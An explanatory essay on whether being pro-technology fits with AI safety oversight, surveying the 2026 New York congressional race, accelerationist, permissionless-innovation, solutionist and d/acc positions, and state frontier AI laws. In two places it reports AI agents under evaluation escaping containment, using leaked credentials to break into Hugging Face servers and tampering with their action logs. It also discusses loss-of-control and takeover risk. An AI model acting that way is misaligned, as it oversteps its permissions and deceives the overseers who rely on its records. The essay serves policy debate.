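# Can one be pro-technology and demand AI safety oversight?

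## The dispute and the parties to it

The dispute over AI safety oversight is about whether someone who wants artificial intelligence to advance can consistently want outsiders to check, and sometimes stop, the companies that build it. Safety oversight covers the duties on AI developers that outsiders can check or enforce. A law may make a developer publish its safety plans, report serious incidents or pay for the harm its product causes. It may also require pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, or a third-party audit, in which an independent body examines the developer's models or safety practices. The argument took its present shape in 2023, mostly in the United States. By June 2026 it was an election issue, at least for donors. Super PACs are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with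 candidates. Those with ties to AI had put more than $50 million into that year's elections, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and former software engineer, sought to represent Manhattan in Congress in the only race where both wings of the AI industry had spent heavily against each other. He likes the technology. In The New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), an interview transcript, he says that he uses AI "all the time", pays for Claude and Gemini, and hopes for progress on autoimmune diseases such as his mother's multiple sclerosis. He also co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse of their systems, but he thinks the act is too weak. While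 it was still a bill, he argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act* for third-party audits as well. His plan for Congress included independent safety testing of powerful models, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). He sees no tension between liking AI and regulating it. He told Zeballos-Roig (2025), in *AI is coming for jobs*, that he saw a need for regulation "exactly because" he believed the bullish case for AI.

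Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed Bores, is funded mainly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) quotes its leaders as saying that his "ideological and politically motivated legislation" would "handcuff" the country's edge in AI. An early ad against him warned of state rules that would "crush innovation". These statements did not explicitly call him anti-AI, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) wrote of "pro- and anti-AI super PACs" and called Leading the Future pro-AI. It named no group on the anti-AI side, though the main groups opposing Leading the Future were the ones backing Bores.

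Bores lost the June primary. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

### Frontier models and the harms in question

The RAISE Act and most proposals like it concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often define them by the computing power used to train them. The same general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question, though nobody built it specifically for any of these tasks. Developers also run these models as agents. A person sets a goal, and the model writes code, operates other programs and corrects its own mistakes for long stretches without step-by-step direction.

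That generality worries safety advocates, a term that covers anyone who campaigns for safety oversight, whatever they think of the technology as a whole. Cyberattack is the least speculative of their worries because it does not depend on a future system. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got past the barriers meant to contain them, collected leaked credentials, used them to enter the servers of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and tampered with the logs of their actions.

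Bores told Zeballos-Roig that the AI abilities that "could help cure disease could help you design a bioweapon". Testing for this danger is awkward because the developer is looking for harmful uses of an ability it wants the model to have.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop them. In the extreme scenario, humans go extinct, and the supposed cause is usually superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Bores told The New York Editorial Board that the median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and that he found this reasonable. Survey answers change with the wording of the question, so the number deserves less weight than his argument that a government should act on any extinction risk "measurable in percentage points".

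The two sides disagree least about everyday harms to users, such as chatbots that are unsafe for children, deepfakes, and leaks of private data. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that both of the big AI super PAC networks want protection for children online. They differ most sharply over whether a single federal standard should override state laws.

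### The parties

Accelerationists hold that AI should develop as fast as possible, with few or no special rules. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide, names the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, as the leading examples, and adds Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, argues that small companies cannot absorb the cost of safety rules. Accelerationists also accuse safety advocates of being a front for companies that want rules to crush their rivals, a form of regulatory capture.

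How far these people oppose regulation is disputed. AFP calls the group "fundamentally opposed to regulation", and Bores says the same of the donors behind Leading the Future. The super PAC says it wants one national framework, and it has endorsed Democrats who say that AI needs regulation. According to CNBC, it even supports the RAISE Act in the weakened form that became law, though it spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. The super PAC gives up little by supporting a law that has already passed. Still, its stated position is better described as support for a few federal rules than as opposition to all rules.

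Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that asks for rules. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it after leaving OpenAI over safety disagreements, and it now builds frontier models. AFP counts Dario Amodei among the "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and notes that critics call him a hypocrite for selling what he warns about. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the main counterweight to Leading the Future, though a spokesman told CNBC that the gift may be used only to educate the public. Public First Action's super PACs and their allies spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what the side resisting rules spent. OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate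 committee for regulation in 2023 and told another in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while working to keep regulation to a minimum.

The academic wing of the safety advocates formed around Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists who led the warnings after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The campaigning wing is broader and less focused on the risk of extinction. The 55 organisations that joined the coalition for the RAISE Act had concerns ranging from general AI policy to chatbots in schools. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that powerful models have many benefits and many dangers, and that "you can't just release them into the wild with no government concern". Most of this camp would say the same, which is not an objection to building the models.

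Others want an outright ban or a pause, meaning a temporary halt or deliberate slowing of frontier development. The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the best-known call for a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Support for a ban on superintelligence does not show what someone thinks of the AI that people already use.

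Other critics trust neither the companies nor the extinction warnings. Sinha argues that the panic over rogue machines and the utopian sales talk both wrongly describe statistical software as a mind, and that good regulation has to begin by dropping that vocabulary. On this view, "rogue agency" is the wrong phrase for what happened at Hugging Face. That may be right, but the agents still got into the servers. Molly White, an independent researcher, has a more political suspicion. She says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the quarrel between the super PACs mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

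Many people fit none of these groups. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio but has spent years dismissing their warnings of existential danger. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, kept pushing his AI transparency bill despite pressure from a Republican White House and won his race for the state Senate. Lasher told both big AI companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them.

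Bores is also hard to classify. Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, a hostile article from the left, criticizes him for often being the only Democrat to vote against other AI bills, including limits on AI in bank lending and hiring, which he mostly considered too broad. He would give data centres priority for permits if they ran largely on renewable energy and paid to upgrade the grid, whereas Lasher supports a moratorium on building them. Bores divides Americans into 10% who want to put the genie back in the bottle, 10% who want to "let it rip" and 80% who see both benefits and harms and want a say. The round numbers come from a campaigner, but the usual two labels do leave out the large middle group he describes.

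### From the pause letter to autumn 2026

- March 2023: Thousands of people, among them Elon Musk, signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked AI labs to stop work on their most powerful systems for six months.
- May 2023: Altman asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to regulate his industry.
- October 2023: Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a founding text for accelerationists.
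- 2024: California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI by State Senator Scott Wiener. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad and a threat to innovation.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with votes from both parties.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launched with $100 million, to oppose "policies that stifle innovation" and the politicians behind them, as Fortune (2025) reported.
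- November 2025: The group made Bores its first target.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after getting lawmakers to weaken its reporting rules and penalties.
- February 2026: Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action.
- June 2026: Lasher beat Bores.

The dispute saw more activity in September 2026 than in any earlier month. Sinha traces the alarm to the Hugging Face incident and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within the decade. Bores told Gioino that sixteen members of Congress contacted him in the days after Coxon resigned. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI firms a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On September 15, Solender (2026)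 reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Sanders presented the superintelligence ban on September 23.

President Trump, by contrast, called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax in September 14 posts quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). The following week he told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and proposed the term as a new name for AI.

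### Three senses of "compatible"

When people say that someone can or can't support AI and also demand oversight of it, they could be making any of three claims. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

Supporting AI and demanding safety oversight are logically compatible if neither position requires denying the other. Whether they are compatible depends on what "support for AI" means, not on costs or opinion polls. Someone who wants AI to help cure multiple sclerosis can consistently ask for safety tests, unless they also hold that no rule should ever delay a release.

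Two aims are compatible in practice if pursuing one does not defeat the other. Aims can be logically consistent and still interfere with each other, as saving money and travelling do. Tan's point about small companies concerns practical compatibility, as does the reply from Nicole Alvarez, a policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, who told Michigan Public that people whose trust is undermined will hesitate to accept the technology in their daily lives. Both may be right about different rules. How compatible support for technology is with safety oversight will depend on which duties a law imposes and on whom.

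Political compatibility is a question of whether people can and do support both at once, and whether a candidate or company that does so can keep its backers. Polls and elections count as evidence here, but Bores's defeat is rather weak evidence because the man who beat him was the favourite, had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg and promised to pursue the same AI rules.

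## What it can mean to be pro-technology

"Pro-technology" is a vaguer term than "safety oversight", which has a fairly definite meaning. A venture capitalist who equates delaying AI with killing calls himself a techno-optimist, and so does a blockchain developer who wants the world to be able to switch off most of its AI computing power in an emergency. Whether supporting AI contradicts demanding oversight depends on which kind of techno-optimism is meant.

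Most of what people mean by "pro-technology" falls into five positions. They differ here in whether they let anyone, including the developer or a government, hold back a model that there is good reason to suspect could do serious harm until it passes a test. People whose principles rule this out cannot support binding pre-deployment testing. It is possible to accept such a delay and still dislike most of the proposed laws.

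### Acceleration as a duty

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that economies grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he reasons that only technology can keep growth going for ever. He thinks markets direct technology better than planners do because buyers and sellers have the relevant knowledge. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

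On this view, people ought to develop AI as fast as they can, and anyone who slows it wrongs the people it would have saved. Developers may build whatever someone will fund and buy, and customers correct their mistakes by no longer buying. The manifesto's wording rules out holding a model back to test it, because even a voluntary delay of a month is a deceleration. Andreessen lists "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the names under which a "demoralization campaign" against technology has run for sixty years.

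The prohibition depends entirely on the word "any". Delaying a medicine does cause deaths, but the count should also include the deaths that a delay prevents. A model that can help stop a pandemic may also help start one, and a test that delays its release could save more people than the delay kills. The manifesto contains no argument that this never happens. Andreessen had offered one a few months earlier, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He dismissed the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity as a category error, and proposed to deal with criminals through existing law and AI used for defence. That is a proper reply, but it concerns the size of the risk. If the duty to accelerate depends on how large the risk is, it is a judgment about harms and benefits, and a bad test result could overturn it. Andreessen also says that he believes in "testing ideas empirically", which is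 hard to reconcile with a moral rule that admits no exceptions.

Other technology enthusiasts objected to the list of enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called Andreessen an iconic technologist but said he went too far near the end of the manifesto. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus called himself a techno-optimist and said that optimism means working on the risks, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

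Andreessen's firm still promotes the essay. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast about the essay. But Leading the Future, which the firm helps fund, says it would accept a few federal rules. Even the manifesto's backers do not seem to lobby for its literal position.

### A presumption of freedom

*Permissionless Innovation*, by Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, contrasts a world where innovators need "the blessing of public officials" with one that generally leaves them free to experiment. Permissionless innovation is the rule that the law should allow new technology by default and restrict it only after someone shows harm.

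The precautionary principle, which More opposes, has weaker and stronger versions. His *The Proactionary Principle* quotes two. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement, covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration of the late 1990s drops the condition that the harm be serious and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A Hawaii bill applied this stronger version to AI. According to Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, the bill would require innovators to show that an innovation "does not cause harm". No developer can show that about a model that will attempt almost any task, so a strict reading would keep every frontier model off the market.

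The RAISE Act, which requires disclosure and reporting, is much closer to Rio than to Hawaii. Opponents of regulation often blur this difference. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* discusses a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who complain that some policymakers in Britain and the United States present any precaution as Luddism.

In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer accepts a stronger case for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". So a presumption of freedom does allow someone to hold back a dangerous model, but the "and" is a problem if it means that all five conditions must hold. Suppose a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The resulting harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, but it is not highly probable that any given user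 will try, and nobody knows whether the attack would come next week or never. A rule that required all five conditions would therefore let the model go on sale.

What this position permits therefore depends on what counts as evidence of harm. If only actual injuries count, no test could justify holding a model back, because tests are meant to happen before anyone is injured. If a model's demonstrated ability to cause harm counts, a failed test is the evidence Thierer asks for. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* sums up his standard as a "concrete, near-term threat". This is looser than the five conditions and could plausibly cover the virus, but it would not cover a forecast about superintelligence that rests on argument alone.

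Max More's proactionary principle is easier to apply. He wrote it after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted technology to extend human life and abilities. Like Thierer, he puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and requires them to count the opportunities a restriction would destroy. But they need only show that a harm has significant probability and severity, and he prefers the measure with the highest expected value.

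That changes the answer for unlikely disasters. If releasing an untested model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is a thousand deaths. A two-month test that removed the danger would be worth having unless the delay did comparable damage. But More also ranks immediate and well-established threats above distant and uncertain ones. A later version of *The Proactionary Principle* adds a requirement that officials revisit a decision once conditions may have changed. More ends by advising people to let a thousand flowers bloom but to "inspect the flowers for signs of infestation".

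Critics of permissionless innovation say that it relies on learning from mistakes, which works only if people survive the mistake and can trace its cause. Thierer's exception answers this objection for known catastrophes. It handles a duty to test less well, because the rule gives no grounds for requiring a test without evidence, and nobody has that evidence before the test. A defender can answer that a presumption against restriction still allows investigation. A law could require developers to run tests and publish the results while leaving them free to release the model. This answer supports disclosure better than it supports a government veto.

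In Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer admits that nobody agrees on what "technological harm" is. He thinks this deeper weakness hurts his side as well as the precautionary one. Two people can share his presumption and still disagree about whether a lost job, a leaked password or a 1% risk of disaster is enough to rebut it.

### Solutionism

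Jason Crawford, founder of the organisation The Roots of Progress, thinks supporters of technology should claim safety as one of its achievements. He made the case in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, a 2023 Roots of Progress essay for readers whose first reaction to talk of AI doom was disgust. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals. Many X-ray technicians lost their hands to amputation because they worked without shielding. Engineers fixed such problems by studying disasters. Crawford considers this a reliable path to safety, and its one drawback is that people had to die first. Later generations began to test drugs and consumer products before sale, and he counts that as progress too.

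Solutionism is the view that people who want a technology should look eagerly for its dangers and solve them so that it can go ahead. Crawford says that such people should not oppose AI safety, "done right", any more than they should oppose "seat belts, fire alarms, or drug trials". Drug trials hold back a possibly dangerous product until it passes, so he can hardly object in principle to holding back an AI model until it passes similar tests.

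He does object to a "new regulatory agency that must review all AI systems" and demand proof of safety before approving them. In the comments on The Roots of Progress' newsletter, he used nuclear power to explain the difference. He considers containment units good safety engineering and credits them with helping to prevent any casualties in the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. He thinks the mistake was adopting a system of review and approval with "no incentive to balance costs and benefits". Officials get blamed for approving a bad reactor, but hardly anyone notices when they reject a good one.

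This distinction is useful, though Crawford's own examples don't fit it neatly. Drug approval is a system of review, in which an agency decides whether trial results are good enough, and he complains in the same essay that concern for safety has delayed lifesaving treatments. He must be objecting to approvers who count harms and ignore benefits, rather than to approval itself. An AI testing body with a legal duty to weigh both harms and benefits, and a deadline for deciding, would avoid most of his criticism.

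One reader protested that everyone on the pro-progress side wants some safety, and that they object only to too much of it, too soon and of the wrong kind. Crawford partly conceded the point, saying he should have written that many see *concern* about safety as the enemy. He also agreed that it would be bad to stop or pause development.

That last concession is hard to reconcile with his method. A commenter on the copy of *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* at LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, distinguished optimistic from pessimistic solutionism. If safety is easy and mistakes are mild, developers can continue while watching for problems. If the problem has many pitfalls and a single mistake could doom everyone, solving it may require a halt until someone knows how to proceed.

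Crawford can reply that engineers learn from real systems, and he praises the US Department of Transportation for letting self-driving cars onto the roads gradually. That reply holds for dangers that first appear on a small scale. He has also discussed insurance, subsidies and bug bounties for AI risk on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. These schemes pay people to find and fix problems, but they don't settle what a developer should do when a model has failed its test and nobody knows how to fix it.

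### Selective acceleration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. He argued that even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, they have some influence over the order, so they should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. For example, a vaccine should be ready before anyone can engineer the virus it protects against.

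Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, turned a version of this into a political programme in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He was responding to Andreessen's manifesto, published a month earlier, and he agrees with much of it. He thinks that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm, and his evidence is a chart of life expectancy on which the world wars are dips in a far larger rise. He disagrees with Andreessen about the direction of technology, because he does not expect the pursuit of profit to pick the right technologies automatically.

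In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says people should build technology that shifts the balance from attack towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. He calls this programme d/acc, or defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". Examples of such technology include clean indoor air and open-source vaccines, which protect against pandemics, and formal verification, which protects against hackers by proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified.

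The second half of the definition separates Buterin from people who would accept almost any control for the sake of safety. He warns against a scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and audio to machines for inspection. Bostrom had sketched it as a hypothetical way to survive very dangerous inventions. When Buterin polled his followers online about a technology too dangerous to release, they overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly. The result fits his own instincts, though his followers are not a representative sample of the public.

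Buterin treats AI as an exception mainly because he is unsure what to compare it with. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that AI may be like the printing press, which people feared but which turned out well, or like the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often gone badly for the species already there. He put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at about 10% in 2023 and 8% or 9% a year later. He also fears that the obvious remedy, putting one powerful organisation in charge of AI, would create an inescapable dictatorship. The podcast's host thought Buterin's 2023 essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a popular doomer account had ever shared approvingly.

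In 2023 Buterin said little about holding back a model. About a year later he admitted this and called a criticism from AI safety advocates the most compelling he had received. They argued that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, accelerating the good is not enough and somebody must "slow down the bad". His first answer was legal liability, which could fall on users, companies that offer AI as a service, developers and even the owners of equipment that an AI hacks. This would give everyone a motive to secure their systems.

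If liability proved too weak, he would want a pause mechanism in reserve. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. The bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two by withholding it. All the chips would stop together, so no government could quietly exempt its army.

Selective acceleration therefore allows someone to hold back a dangerous model, and potentially a whole generation of them. Buterin worries about who makes that decision. He disagreed with critics who said that California's SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for the most expensive models, threatened open-source AI. He thought the bill's larger fault was its cost threshold, which new training methods would soon make obsolete.

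Buterin has held this position since. In May, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that offer safety without taking away freedom, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a conversation published by Andreessen's own firm. In November, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) rejected the idea that safety-minded labs should build the dangerous system before anyone else does. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he prefers open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

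Critics doubt that anyone can tell defensive technology from offensive. This is hardest with AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps the owner patch them and attackers exploit them. Who gains more depends on who gets the model first and how fast the owner patches the flaws. In persuasion, AI may favour the attacker, because training a model to change people's minds is easier than training one to notice that somebody is misleading them.

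Buterin asks for tools that are "more effective when used to build and to protect" than to destroy. An air filter clearly qualifies, but whether a general-purpose AI model does depends on how it is used. For AI, he ends up relying on liability and an emergency brake, and liability is itself a form of safety oversight.

### Institutional adaptation

In November 2026 three AI researchers announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains its outlook with a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society. The other shows how seriously they take bottlenecks between a new ability and its effects. These bottlenecks include regulation, professional habits and the slowness of large organisations.

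Technological determinists take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this quadrant and, with some surprise, several of the industry's strongest critics, whose main plan for keeping society safe is to slow the models down. People in the opposite quadrant know the bottlenecks well and want to keep them, and they insist that technology fit existing professions and procedures. The missing quadrant is for people who take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously.

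Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where determinists say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and their opponents point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials and ask how to speed them up, perhaps by testing drugs in computer simulations. They are also impatient with resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers.

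The essay appeared in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its name with a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They argued there that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They did not use "normal" to mean unimportant. The 2026 essay calls advanced AI transformative and expects its abilities to keep improving quickly.

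Being pro-technology in this sense means reforming institutions so that society can use AI well and withstand its failures. This is compatible with holding back a dangerous model. Kapoor and colleagues favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" and accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so a test that stops one release mostly postpones the danger. They therefore stress resilience, the ability to absorb an attack or accident and recover, and call it the most neglected defence. Buterin similarly warns that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now.

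The difficulty is that if slow institutions delay the benefits of AI, they will delay resilience as well. A health service that needs ten years to adopt a useful diagnostic tool is unlikely to prepare for an engineered virus in six months. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that AI has further to go than its test scores suggest. They see a growing gap between how well it does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first trials.

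This evidence bears on whether AI will soon run its own research. It gives little reason to worry less about hacking, where success is easy to check. The need for resilience against hacking is itself a reason to test models before release, since a delay of a few weeks gives software owners time to fix the flaws a model can exploit.

The chart is also a little unfair to safety advocates. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence permanently may belong in the determinist corner. But someone can campaign for incident reports and audits without being a determinist, and resilience depends on the information they provide.

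### Two hard cases

A person can want more nuclear power, gene editing and faster drug approval, yet fear superintelligence. By the manifesto's standards, this person is an ally on the first three and an enemy on the fourth. Buterin's views are similar. He is excited by longevity research and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but he wants developers to build AI as a tool rather than a highly autonomous agent.

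The other four positions have room for such a person, who still has to explain what makes AI different. One good reason is that an AI failure could be worldwide and irreversible. A reactor accident does most of its damage in one region and a bad drug harms the people who take it, but nobody may be able to recall a superintelligence that has escaped control. This is a better reason than the lack of proof that AI is safe, because nobody has proved gene editing safe either, and someone who wants faster drug approval is asking regulators to accept less proof. But it also applies to experiments that make viruses more contagious, so a biotechnology enthusiast who relies on it has to accept limits there too. Anyone who accepts those limits is applying one rule to every technology and getting a different answer for AI because the facts differ. Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm works the same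 way, though he would dispute the facts.

The other case is one of Crawford's readers, who was "quite pro technology" but valued privacy intensely and distrusted AI from places driven by money and prone to groupthink. Many people who use a chatbot every day feel much the same about the company behind it.

A person can want the benefits of a technology without trusting the firm that creates it. Andreessen would see a conflict here, since he treats technology and markets as a single "techno-capital machine". But he also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that creators of technology capture only about 2% of its value and the rest goes to society. By that estimate, most of the reason to want a technology is its value to people other than its creators.

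People can distrust AI companies without wanting AI to slow down. Distrust leads more naturally to third-party audits, because customers want someone other than the seller to check the product, and to laws against specific abuses, which Thierer accepts. It can also lead to open models that people run on their own machines, outside the company's control. If a later test goes badly, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. People who want open models because they distrust the companies therefore have an especially strong reason to insist on testing before release.

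## What safety oversight asks of AI developers

Safety advocates' demands differ mainly in how far each can hold back a model that its developer wants to sell. Testing before release is one of the heavier demands. The frontier AI laws that American states have passed mostly require only published safety plans and reports of serious accidents. Audits, liability and compulsory tests go further, and a government power to block a release goes furthest.

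California's legislature started with a demanding bill, SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost at least $100 million in computing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the bill's duties for developers, companies that supply their computing power, and auditors. One of the most disputed clauses was a "kill switch", which would have required developers to be ready to shut down a model completely, including any copies. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome.

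The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with dozens of companies and universities, objected that SB 1047 would discourage open-source development and leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. Governor Newsom also criticized the bill as too narrow, writing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous.

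Newsom then commissioned an expert report, and its recommendations became SB 53. A California Assembly analysis describes the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes the kill switch.

### Published safety plans

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it looks for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must review the framework every year and justify any important change within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish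 a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes a chatbot harming individual teenagers in separate incidents, as well as a crash in share prices.

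Compliance mostly takes staff time, and the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. A single maximum penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

SB 53 gives nobody the power to block a model's release. A developer could find a danger, disclose it and release the model anyway. But the law penalises developers that break their own frameworks, so a company that has promised not to release any model that fails a certain test risks a fine if it releases one anyway. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

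The same act sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, if the state finds the money. Newsom's office announced the law in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025). A public cluster would help build more AI, which goes beyond the claim governors make about most bills they sign, that they are good for business.

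New York has largely copied California. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarizes the amendments to the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026. They create an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. The office has broad authority to write further rules, which California did not give its agency. The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

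Illinois followed with SB 315. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template but differing in deadlines, fines and audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Full duties apply to | developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | the same | the same |
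| Incident reports due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Whistleblower rules | yes | no | yes |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Power to block a release | no | no | no |

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

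A published plan describes what a company intends to do, while incident reports show what went wrong, but only if the legal definition of an incident is broad enough. California and New York include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

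The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. It is not reported to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. The agents tampered with logs, but they did so during an evaluation, and lawyers could argue about what that evaluation was designed to provoke. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill, would count any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not it injures anyone, which is a better definition for a law meant to give early warning.

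Reporting an incident takes little effort, though a company may fear that the report will hurt its reputation. California limits that risk by exempting the reports from its public records law. The public will get an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

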